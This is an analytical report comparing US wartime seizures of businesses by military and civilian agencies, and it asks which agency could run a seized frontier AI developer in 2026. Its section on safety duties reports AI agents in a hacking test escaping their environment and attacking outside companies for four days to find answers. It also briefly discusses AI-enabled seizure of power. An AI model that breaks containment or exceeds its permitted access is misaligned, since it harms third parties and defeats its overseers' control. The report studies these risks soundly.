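After the first Montgomery Ward seizure, Avery said the company had lost its property "by force and bayonets", according to Sharing History, a history website. Yet a civilian department had been in charge, and the Army's general later let Avery keep his desk. The way an operator treated a stubborn owner affected how a seizure looked more than the operator's department did.

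Both Commerce seizures also had legal weaknesses that military operation would not have fixed. Roosevelt and Truman cited no specific statute, and each faced a company determined to sue. Justice Black noted in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman reported the steel seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, but Congress took no action. An Army colonel won the Ken-Rad case and the Interior Department won the mine workers' case, but the War Labor Disputes Act had authorized both of those seizures.

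The lack of a statute did not always cause trouble. Roosevelt cited no statute at Kearny in 1941, where both sides had asked for the seizure. Legitimacy became a serious question when an owner wanted to fight the seizure and had a good legal argument. A civilian operator may have made people somewhat more willing to accept a seizure, but the surviving evidence is too thin to show it.

### Did expertise decide success?

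Expertise mattered most when an agency actually ran the business. The clearest examples are the San Pedro shipyard, which the Navy handed to Todd Shipyards, and the Toledo, Peoria and Western Railroad, for which the Office of Defense Transportation already had a railroad manager.

The Navy's knowledge of aircraft was not enough to get planes produced at Brewster, where Henry Kaiser, a shipbuilder, did better than the directors the Navy first installed. At Montgomery Ward, the Army knew no more about selling by mail than the Commerce Department did, but it had experience taking over hostile companies.

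Agencies that removed a company's leaders sometimes kept consulting them. When the Navy returned the Kearny yard in January 1942, Time reported that the company's officers had remained available throughout, giving what the Navy called "damned good advice". This makes it harder to credit the Navy alone for the yard's record under Admiral Bowen.

An agency needed very little knowledge of the industry when it operated a seized firm only in name. According to a notice read to the court and reproduced by Lone Dissent, Sawyer's organization for the steel mills included a controller, who would set up financial reporting systems, and a production division, which would review the managers' reports. This organization could monitor the mills while the companies ran them, but it could not have run the mills itself.

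The Interior Department's inspectors knew what was wrong in the coal mines, but Secretary Krug, who also had to keep up the supply of coal, closed the dangerous mines only after the Centralia explosion.

### Why workers and owners reacted differently

An agency running a seized business needed the cooperation of two groups that usually wanted opposite things. Workers tended to welcome a seizure aimed at their employer, whichever agency ran the business. They cooperated with the Navy at Kearny, the Army in Detroit, the Office of Defense Transportation on the Toledo, Peoria and Western, and mostly with the Commerce Department in steel.

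Owners were easier to deal with when the union was the defiant party. According to Fairchild and Grossman, companies cooperated and acted as the Army's agents in most plant seizures. Avery, Dodge and McNear refused to cooperate because the seizures were meant to impose terms they had already rejected.

Neither workers nor companies always took the same view of seizure. Workers at Kearny and Montgomery Ward were disappointed when the operating agency did not deliver the terms they expected, while the steel companies were willing to tolerate government possession if wages stayed the same.

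The unions objected to the government's neutral policy in the Army's 1948 railroad seizure. The government took possession to prevent a strike and told the companies and unions to settle wages between themselves. A judge ruled that the workers were employees of the United States and barred them from striking, while the companies' managers went on running the trains. The Railway Labor Executives' Association complained that the government had taken control of the employees but not of the revenue. It demanded that the government take the revenue too and bargain over wages itself. The government refused, and kept to its position until the unions and railroads settled.

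Willcox and Landis admired the intention to leave the parties alone but thought the policy defeated it, because the workers lost their right to strike while the railroads kept their profits. They suggested that what the government did with a company's profits could strongly affect whether workers believed the government was really in control. No operator in these cases tried taking the profits from a cooperative company, so the suggestion remains untested.

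### The selection problem

A success rate for each agency would be misleading because presidents gave them different kinds of disputes. The Army handled riots and several defiant owners whom no other department wanted. Interior handled only coal, so it faced John L. Lewis every time. Commerce faced two hostile owners without clear statutory authority. Even a good operator might have failed in some of these cases, and the Toledo dispute ended so quickly that almost any operator would have succeeded.

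The type of dispute greatly affected how long the Army held a firm. It held the Toledo plants for only two days, because the quarrel there was between unions, but it held S. A. Woods, whose owner would not accept the board's terms, for three years.

The most useful comparison between agencies is S. A. Woods with the Toledo, Peoria and Western, both of which Roosevelt seized in 1942 because their owners had defied the War Labor Board. Both operators kept the business running for about three years and carried out the terms the owner had resisted, and neither owner accepted the result. The civilian office started faster but had an easier business to run, so these two cases give little reason to think a military operator was better or worse.

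Truman seized the railroads in 1946 and again in 1948, both times in peacetime and shortly before a threatened strike. The engineers and trainmen struck anyway in 1946, when the Office of Defense Transportation was in charge, but a court stopped the strike in 1948, when the Army ran the railroads. Between the two seizures, the Supreme Court had ruled in the mine workers' case that judges could issue injunctions against strikes at seized properties. That ruling explains the difference better than the change of operator does.

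Montgomery Ward, the comparison that officials actually used, is weaker, because so much besides the operator had changed between the two seizures.

### What historians have concluded

Fairchild and Grossman based their chapter assessing the Army's seizures mainly on John Ohly's manuscript, so their views are close to his and to those of the War Department's labor officials. They judged seizure an "unqualified success" at keeping plants running. That fits most of the factories the Army ran, but not the coal mines or the railroads, where strikes began or continued under government possession.

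Blackman looked at a longer period, beginning with Abraham Lincoln's seizure of the Philadelphia and Reading Railroad in 1864, according to Ragan's (1968) review of his book, *Presidential Seizure in Labor Disputes by John L. Blackmun* [sic]. He studied 71 seizures as one of several ways in which nine presidents had kept businesses running. Other ways included prosecuting strike leaders and replacing strikers with soldiers or civilians. The three purposes he identified behind presidential intervention were stopping violence, keeping up production and mediating a settlement.

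The Army's record on all three purposes is more mixed than Fairchild and Grossman's verdict implies. The Army was good at stopping violence and usually good at restoring production, but it tried to stay out of settlements. The Interior Department reached a settlement with the miners, but they struck again within six months. The two departments disagreed about whether an operator should bargain, and neither approach reliably produced labor peace.

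Blackman did not organize his book around that disagreement. The table of contents published by Harvard University Press lists chapters on resistance to seizure, ways to overcome it and how far the government should interfere with managers, but none on the choice of operating agency, which he recorded in an appendix. Another appendix covers the enforcement of contested rulings in 49 of the 71 seizures. In those cases somebody was resisting a decision, so the operator had to do more than keep a plant open.

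Blackman and the Army's historians also differed on what the government needed most. Fairchild and Grossman report the War Department's view that plant seizure was a makeshift and that only a national service law could solve the underlying problem. Blackman, in Ragan's account, stressed that a president could not go far with seizure unless Congress and the Supreme Court approved. He also argued that a government that takes away the right to strike or to lock workers out must use its power "responsibly". Willcox and Landis thought the government had acted without a plan in the 1948 railroad seizure, and they concluded that legislatures should pass a careful seizure law before the next emergency, even if nobody ever had to use it.

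## What an operator would need to keep a frontier AI developer working

Most of the businesses that Roosevelt and Truman seized already knew how to make their product, and the operating agency only had to keep production going. A frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, has to keep improving its product. If the operator only preserved the company as it stood on the day of the seizure, it would soon fall behind.

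### What there is to run

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former engineer at one such company, likens frontier AI developers in some ways to heavy industry, since they use land, electricity and enormous computing power to turn data into models. Unlike a steel mill, however, they have no settled recipe. A training run, the long computation that produces a model, may succeed for reasons nobody understands, or give disappointing results that take painstaking work to explain. Much of what researchers know about training models is not written down, so an operator could not seize it along with the files.

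Other companies own much of the computing that frontier AI developers use. jhallard writes that developers have promised to buy computing worth billions or tens of billions of dollars and counted on future investors to help pay for it. In May 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was renting a data center from Elon Musk, whose own AI company competes with it. An agency that took over such a developer would acquire contracts, large bills and few machines. The Army was able to keep Air Associates going with advance payments on its contracts, but the operator of an AI developer might have to find billions of dollars as soon as private investors held back.

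The developer's most valuable possession is its models' weights, the numbers learned in training. They are computer files, and anyone who copies them can run the models on suitable hardware. When the Army dismissed Harry Dodge from S. A. Woods, he could not take the shell plant with him, but a dismissed AI executive might be able to take the weights. Weights also lose their value quickly, and jhallard estimates that a model the government obtained would fall behind the best commercial ones within a quarter.

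The operator would therefore depend on the staff to produce the next model. Lee (2026) put OpenAI's workforce in the thousands, but a much smaller group does the research that matters most. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for the best researchers drove pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so a researcher can resign and join a competitor at once, and many are already rich enough not to need the job. Replacing them is hard even with a large budget. Meta spent heavily to hire leading researchers from its rivals but had not caught up by early 2026, which jhallard takes as evidence that a successful team is more than a collection of talented people.

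### Foreign staff and security clearances

The government has already shown how easily it can cut a developer's staff off from their own work. On June 12, 2026, it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Permanent residents were exempt, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans in real time, so it turned both models off for every customer.

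The US order on Anthropic's AI models was based on export controls. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that letting a foreign employee in California use a controlled model can count as an export. Almost a week after the order, many employees still did not know the reason for it. "Does anyone know what to believe?" one asked, according to NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*.

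A military operator would probably go further and require security clearances, which normally only US citizens can hold. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, cites a source who said that officials discussing an executive order on AI had floated a similar restriction, a ban on foreign nationals working on such models, though it never reached a draft. jhallard thinks clearances would split the workforce and put barriers between teams that need to talk to each other.

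The number of people such a rule would exclude is hard to estimate. Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, found that the government approved 219 people for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That figure leaves out permanent residents and people on other visas, and it does not show how many of the 219 still work there. But the operator could not treat foreign researchers as marginal, because losing even a few specialists could delay a training run.

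### Why the wartime tools fit badly

The 1943 Act froze the terms of employment at a seized plant, and the Army liked this rule because it kept officers out of wage disputes. In an AI company, the rule would drive people away. Researchers could resign one at a time without striking, as even the 1943 Act allowed, and competitors could offer them pay that the operator could not match. Researchers also receive much of their pay in shares, whose value would probably fall if the government took possession, so their income could shrink even if the operator kept every term of their contracts. An operator would need the power to raise pay, which Charles Sawyer had in the steel mills but was reluctant to use.

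The draft has no close equivalent today. The United States has drafted nobody since 1973, so engineers do not depend on deferments as aircraft workers did. The nearest substitute is a threat to foreign employees' visas. Anthropic told investors in an October 2026 filing that its positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", as Rahman reports. The government has also proposed ending the 60-day period in which foreign workers may stay in the country after losing a job. The change might discourage some of them from quitting before finding another employer. But if the government carried out a threat to visas, it would expel the researchers it needed.

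Threats also work better on jobs where it is easy to see whether the work is being done. In Philadelphia the Army could see whether a trolley driver had reported for duty and whether the trolley was running. A manager cannot easily tell whether a researcher has no good ideas or is withholding them. In jhallard's invented scenario of how coercion might go wrong, employees don't strike, but they stop working late, write more formal messages and take twice as long to deliver a model that the government has demanded. The scenario is a guess, though jhallard has worked in such a company.

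Guards would help least. Soldiers were useful at Inglewood and Bendix because pickets were keeping willing employees out. No crowd blocks the entrance to an AI company, and its staff can work over a network on computers in another state. Guards could keep intruders out of an office or a data center, but a thief could send model weights out electronically or use an employee's legitimate access. To prevent this, the operator would need security engineers, whom other employers also want.

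### Why nominal operation would leave the old managers in charge

During the war the government usually wanted a seized company to keep making the same thing, so it could leave the managers alone. If the government seized an AI developer, it would probably do so because it disagreed with the managers about what to train, which safeguards to keep or who may use the models. If the chief executive became the government's manager, as the steel presidents did in 1952, he or she would still choose the next training run and decide when a model was ready for release. Officials could overrule the executive, but without technical staff of their own they would have to rely on the executive's account of the risks and alternatives.

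A Lawfare article on the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic distinguishes between a demand for the existing model without contractual limits on its use and a demand that the company retrain the model to remove its restrictions. An operator could meet the first demand by signing a new contract, but the second would be harder to enforce because it would require researchers willing to do the retraining.

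The government can stop a release without seizing the company. The June order took two models offline within hours, and no official took possession of Anthropic. Seizing the company would mainly be useful if the government wanted it to produce something, which would require the staff's cooperation.

Under direct operation, a new board could replace the chief executive, as the War Department did at Air Associates, but jhallard points out that the board could not make researchers stay or try their best.

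Developers are trying to automate as much of their research as they can, and jhallard admits that the staff's bargaining power may shrink as developers succeed. A company of executives supervising automated research would be much easier for a government to control than one that depends on a few hundred researchers. Nobody knows how soon research will be automated to that extent, or whether the last few experts will ever be replaceable.

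### How staff regard military control

*Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employee objections in 2018 helped persuade Google not to renew its work on Project Maven, in which the military used AI to analyze aerial surveillance images from drones. Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work, so the military was still able to get the technology.

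In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models without limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own companies to refuse permission for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight", as quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They also objected to the department's threat to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial priorities, to make Anthropic adapt its model to military needs.

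Lee counted 176 signers at Google and 47 at OpenAI on a Friday in late February. By Monday the figures were 691 and 96, according to The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI*. Employees took other steps as well:

- More than 100 Google AI employees asked Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to adopt Anthropic's two limits for Google's Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*.
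- In March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the government.
- In April more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse all classified work, because harmful uses could occur without their knowledge. More than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers signed, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*.

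A military operator would find the April demand the hardest to meet, since it could hardly promise to do no classified work. But the signers were a small minority. The 691 at Google were less than 0.4 percent of its roughly 187,000 employees, although the share among AI researchers must have been higher.

Signing a letter is also much easier than resigning. OpenAI agreed to a Pentagon contract despite the protests, and Nolan names one person who left over it, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) mentions other well-known people who quit in February for different reasons: the head of a safety team at Anthropic, an OpenAI researcher worried about advertising, and two co-founders of Musk's xAI. These cases do not give a turnover rate, and none of these people was responding to a seizure, but they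 suggest that an operator should expect a few important departures more than a mass walkout.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast such research advances. The statement had 1,134 signers that day, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and more than 1,200 soon afterwards.

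The signers wanted the means to slow down later if necessary, but did not ask for a pause or a government takeover. They also differed in their views. One signer, an OpenAI researcher, hoped the new controls would not become excessive, and another, a Google employee, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, and Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, quotes both companies agreeing with the general aim. The statement is therefore poor evidence of what employees would do against their managers' wishes.

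It does show that many of the people who opposed military demands, or worked alongside those who did, were not against government involvement as such. Their response to a seizure would depend largely on its purpose. An operator that promised more time for safety work might find supporters, as wartime operators did when they took a union's side, while one that came to remove limits on weapons would probably face resistance. However, the signers worried that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind, and seizing one company would not slow its competitors.

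Some employees have since become more impatient. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Staff at several companies then urged their executives to pause development, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). A former OpenAI employee announced a coalition to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments, and asked current employees to consider how they could use their leverage by staying. Curi thinks any deal between the companies and Washington will also have to satisfy the companies' top scientists.

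### The safety duties an operator would inherit

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into another company. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, and had reduced the models' usual tendency to refuse harmful requests. According to The Decoder, the agents exploited an unknown software flaw, reached a machine with internet access and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They also targeted Modal Labs, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*.

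OpenAI said the agents were intent on solving the exercises and concluded that Hugging Face might host the answers. The Indian Express reported that the attacks lasted four days and ended when the agents were detected and shut down.

An operating agency would be responsible from its first day for tests like this one, in which OpenAI failed to keep its own models inside the test environment. It could not avoid the danger by ordering the company to leave every safeguard on, because developers reduce safeguards to learn what a model can do. It would need people who could judge whether a test environment was secure, watch what the agents were doing and shut them down quickly.

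The agency would also have to decide when to stop work. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September. An agency that had seized a developer to get better models would be reluctant to do the same, just as Julius Krug put off closing dangerous mines while the country needed coal. The people in most danger in the mines were the miners, who knew the risks and could walk out, whereas Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. The government would have to settle in advance whether it or the shareholders would pay if AI agents under its control damaged another company, since the coal regulations left such claims with the owners.

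An operator could also lose staff after a safety failure. After the breach, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and Coxon named the breach among the incidents that had increased his fears before he resigned. If something similar happened under a government operator, the researchers most worried about safety might leave first, and the agency would need them to prevent another failure.

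## Military, civilian or new agency: candidates to run an AI developer

A president who wanted to take over an AI developer in 2026 could not simply copy Roosevelt's seizure orders. The War Labor Disputes Act has expired, and since the 1952 steel ruling a president has had little chance in court without a statute. Two older laws still authorize seizures, but only of companies that refuse or fail to fill government orders. Neither requires the president to have the military run the company.

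### What the law allows

The main law is the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* provision, section 4882 of title 10 (formerly section 2538), which descends from section 9 of the 1940 draft act. In time of war, "or when war is imminent", the president may order necessary products from a manufacturer "through the head of any department". Under the full text in *10 USC 2538*, he may take immediate possession of a plant if its owner refuses to give the order priority, to make what the department wants, or to sell at a price the department considers reasonable. The owner receives "a fair and just rental", and refusal is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

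The provision, which Congress wrote for factories, covers plants that make, or could readily switch to making, arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces". An AI developer could argue that it has no plant, because it trains its models in data centers that other companies own, and that developing software is not manufacturing. The judges in the Montgomery Ward case disagreed about whether a retailer was engaged in production, so it is hard to predict how a court would treat an AI developer.

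The other law is section 18 of the 1948 draft act, which Truman chose not to use in 1952. It remains in the U.S. Code as 50 U.S.C. § 3816, *Utilization of industry*, and the president can use it without a war. Its special clause for steel producers requires the president to act through the Secretary of Defense and the armed forces. If Truman had relied on that clause, he could not have put Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer in charge of the mills.

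Both laws would help most if the armed forces wanted a model that its developer refused to supply, but they would help little if the government thought a developer's next model was too dangerous, because that company would not have refused an order.

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which officials mention more often, does not authorize them to run a company. Its first title lets the president make a company accept government orders and put them ahead of other work, and lets the president allocate scarce materials. The original act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply. When the Pentagon threatened to use the act to make Anthropic adapt its model, the company could have answered that it did not sell a model without its usual limits.

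The Defense Production Act may still work as a threat. Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chip designer Nvidia on November 12, 2026, and the board reinstated him eleven days later after Trump lobbied it directly, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy had discussed using the act to get Huang back. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations had happened, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. The act gives the president no explicit power to install a chief executive, but he could have hurt Nvidia's profits by forcing it to shift production to military projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law*. Trump got the executive he wanted without seizing the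 company, whereas the War Department was already holding the Air Associates plant when it made the directors replace their president in 1941.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025, is the modern counterpart of the Army and the Navy as operators of seized firms. Its dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence of what it would want from an AI developer.

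The Defense Department sought to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When talks broke down in February 2026, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. The designation lets the department remove a company's products from its own systems and stop its contractors from using them in defense work. He issued the formal determination on March 3, four days after the announcement.

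The government used two procurement laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one designation was unlawful and that officials had made it to punish the company for its public criticism. She found they wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

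On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep the model from doing work the department considered necessary and within the contract. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the legal question depended on what Anthropic did, not on its motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

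The majority's reasoning would apply to other developers too, because every developer trains its models and decides what they will refuse to do. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter its government version of Claude after delivery. The judges found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

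Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the company, noting that the Pentagon was still interested in Anthropic's Mythos model for its cybersecurity abilities. The government opposed a rehearing on November 18, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude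 while other federal agencies could still use it.

The dispute suggests that a military operator would want to decide for itself, within the law, how to use a model, and to control the training that makes the model refuse tasks. Seizing the company would give the military legal authority over both.

The department chose to stop buying from Anthropic. The Army had no quick replacement for Air Associates in 1941, but in 2026 the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, which accepted a contract during the dispute. The Pentagon would have more reason to seize a developer if one company were clearly ahead of the others.

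The Defense Department would be strongest on security. It includes the National Security Agency, which has decades of experience in protecting secret networks. It also buys AI systems and has people who know how it wants to use them, but training them takes very different expertise. Its main weakness would be a lack of independence, because it would be both operator and customer. The Army was also the customer when it took over North American Aviation, but it only wanted more planes of a kind the company already made. At an AI developer, the department might want to remove safeguards, and its own officers would then judge whether that was safe. It would also probably have the most trouble winning over staff, some of whom have already protested against the uses it asked for.

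### The choice of 1946

The United States has had to decide once before whether soldiers or civilians should control a dangerous new technology. The Army's Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, mostly through contractors. The chemical company DuPont ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory. When the war ended, many scientists went home and the project's future was undecided.

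In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill, known as May-Johnson after its sponsors, for a part-time commission on which military officers could serve. Robert Patterson, who had kept the Army at S. A. Woods and was now Secretary of War, wanted Congress to pass it quickly. So did General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. They argued that the project would decay without a permanent authority over it, and that the bomb's secrets needed strict protection.

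Many of the project's scientists organized against the bill. They feared that officers would put weapons ahead of everything else, and that heavy penalties for security breaches would keep researchers from talking to one another. Truman withdrew his support, and Senator Brien McMahon proposed a full-time civilian commission. Opponents of his bill argued that it shut the armed forces out of decisions about their most powerful weapon. They gained ground in February 1946, when news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Under the compromise, the five commissioners were civilians, but a military committee could object to their decisions and appeal to the president through the service secretaries.

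Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, and the Atomic Energy Commission took over on January 1, 1947. Its main business was still making bombs, its work was still secret, and contractors still ran the plants and laboratories. The University of California remained at Los Alamos, while General Electric had already replaced DuPont at Hanford. The most visible effect of civilian control came in 1948, when the military asked for custody of the bombs and Truman left them with the commission.

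From the 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics complained that it was too close to the industry. Congress split the two jobs in 1974. Julius Krug had faced a similar conflict in the coal mines, where he was responsible for both output and safety. An agency that ran an AI developer would face the same conflict unless somebody else decided whether its models were safe to release.

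The Atomic Energy Commission is a better precedent for founding a public AI program than for seizing a company. The government already owned the bomb plants, so no hostile owner sued, and the contractors had agreed to do the work. Setting up the commission also took fifteen months from the first bill to the handover, while Roosevelt and Truman usually needed an operator within a day of signing a seizure order. Krug set up the Coal Mines Administration that fast, but inside the existing Interior Department and with borrowed naval officers. A new agency could run a seized AI developer only if Congress had created it in advance, or if an existing department held the company until the agency was ready.

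### The Energy Department

The Energy Department, which Congress created in 1977, inherited much of the Atomic Energy Commission's work. Contractors run all but one of its seventeen national laboratories, which have large supercomputers and staff who use AI in scientific research. Scientists at three of the laboratories design and maintain nuclear weapons, so the department already manages classified work by highly trained civilians employed by contractors.

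The wartime record supports this arrangement. The most successful direct operations relied on an experienced outside company, as when the Navy brought in Todd Shipyards at San Pedro. The Energy Department already knows how to write and supervise such contracts, whereas the War Department had to work this out from scratch at S. A. Woods. But the Energy Department would struggle to find a suitable contractor, because the companies best able to run Anthropic's research are OpenAI and Google, and hiring either would give it a competitor's secrets. A new company of Anthropic's own researchers might avoid this problem, if they agreed to form one.

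The Energy Department's security record is mixed. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee and reached the building that stored its enriched uranium. Contractors ran and guarded the plant. Thieves trying to copy model weights would more likely come in over a network, where the laboratories' experience with classified computing would be more useful than fences.

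The Department of Energy would be more independent than the Department of Defense, because it does not fight wars and has less interest in removing a model's limits on weapons or surveillance. Some AI researchers would see it as a military employer because it makes nuclear warheads for the armed forces, but many scientists know its laboratories from university research and might accept it more readily than military leadership. It has no experience with a product that millions of people use every day, and its contractors pay far less than the leading AI companies.

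### The Commerce Department

Commerce Department officials do the work closest to overseeing AI developers. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models, and its Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, the kind of power used for the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

These offices check what companies make and decide who may have it, which is a different job from running a company. The testing center may be too small even for its current work, so it could hardly manage an AI developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed federal framework that would require the center to evaluate models before release. Under the framework, the center could not block a model, and a developer could release one if the center missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the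 requirement would bind developers only to the extent that the center had the staff and tools to keep up with about five companies.

Commerce has also become an investor. The department was behind deals with 27 of the 41 companies in which the government holds or has sought a stake, according to a libertarian research group's list cited in the Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick's Federal Takeover Attempt*. The article also cites a Reuters report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tried in July to get 51 percent of Pure Lithium, a battery company. The company offered 9.9 percent, and its lawyers wrote that the department was "fixed on 51%". Lutnick reportedly said that the government needed control so that the Pentagon and other agencies could use the batteries. Cato opposes such stakes on principle, but the figures it reports raise doubts about whether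 Commerce could judge a developer impartially. If the department held shares in the company or its competitors, its decisions on releasing models would affect the value of its own investments.

Montgomery Ward and the steel companies both fought Commerce in wartime, so there is no reason to expect that owners would welcome it now. Commerce's lack of staff would also matter more at an AI developer than it did in steel if the government had taken over the developer to overrule its managers.

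### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on Truth Social and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.

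The Super Intelligence Force was given less power than its name suggests. It is to coordinate federal policy and, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to recommend what the government should do about AI. Part of that work is finding better ways to respond to AI incidents under existing authorities, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Neither STL.News nor Mint mentions a statute or executive order that gives the Force powers of its own. Trump had signed an order five days earlier, but it dealt with terminology, directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of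 "Artificial Intelligence". The Force will not be a research laboratory, according to the Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, which also notes that Clayton is a lawyer and former financial regulator with no background in AI research.

Under section 4882, the president must act through the head of a department. On an ordinary reading, neither the Force nor Clayton's intelligence office is a department. Trump could name the Secretary of Defense or Commerce as the legal operator and let the Force direct him, much as Francis Biddle directed the Commerce Department's operation at Montgomery Ward. Confusion over who was in charge could be dangerous at an AI developer if someone had to decide quickly whether to shut down a model.

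Clayton's other job as head of American intelligence would also make the Force hard to accept as an operator. If he controlled a company that handles millions of private conversations, users would have reason to worry about surveillance, whatever he intended.

### One national project, or several companies

Some people want the government to run AI development long term, not only in an emergency. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work. It proposed long-term government contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Supporters of a national project argue that it could protect model weights better than competing companies do and keep the United States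 ahead of China.

The commission's proposal fits the historical record better than a seizure would. The Manhattan Project hired willing contractors, and the wartime agencies did their best work where a capable company wanted the job. Seizing one developer would give the government a single research team, probably a resentful one, while the developer's competitors continued their work.

The main argument against a single project is that whoever controlled it could use it to seize power. In 2025 Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organization, warned that advanced AI could make it easier for a small group to do so. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse, but AI systems might eventually do their work instead. If one project had the only systems capable of this, whoever controlled it would face few rivals. It is therefore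 safer for several developers to have comparable models and for outsiders to see how the developers use them.

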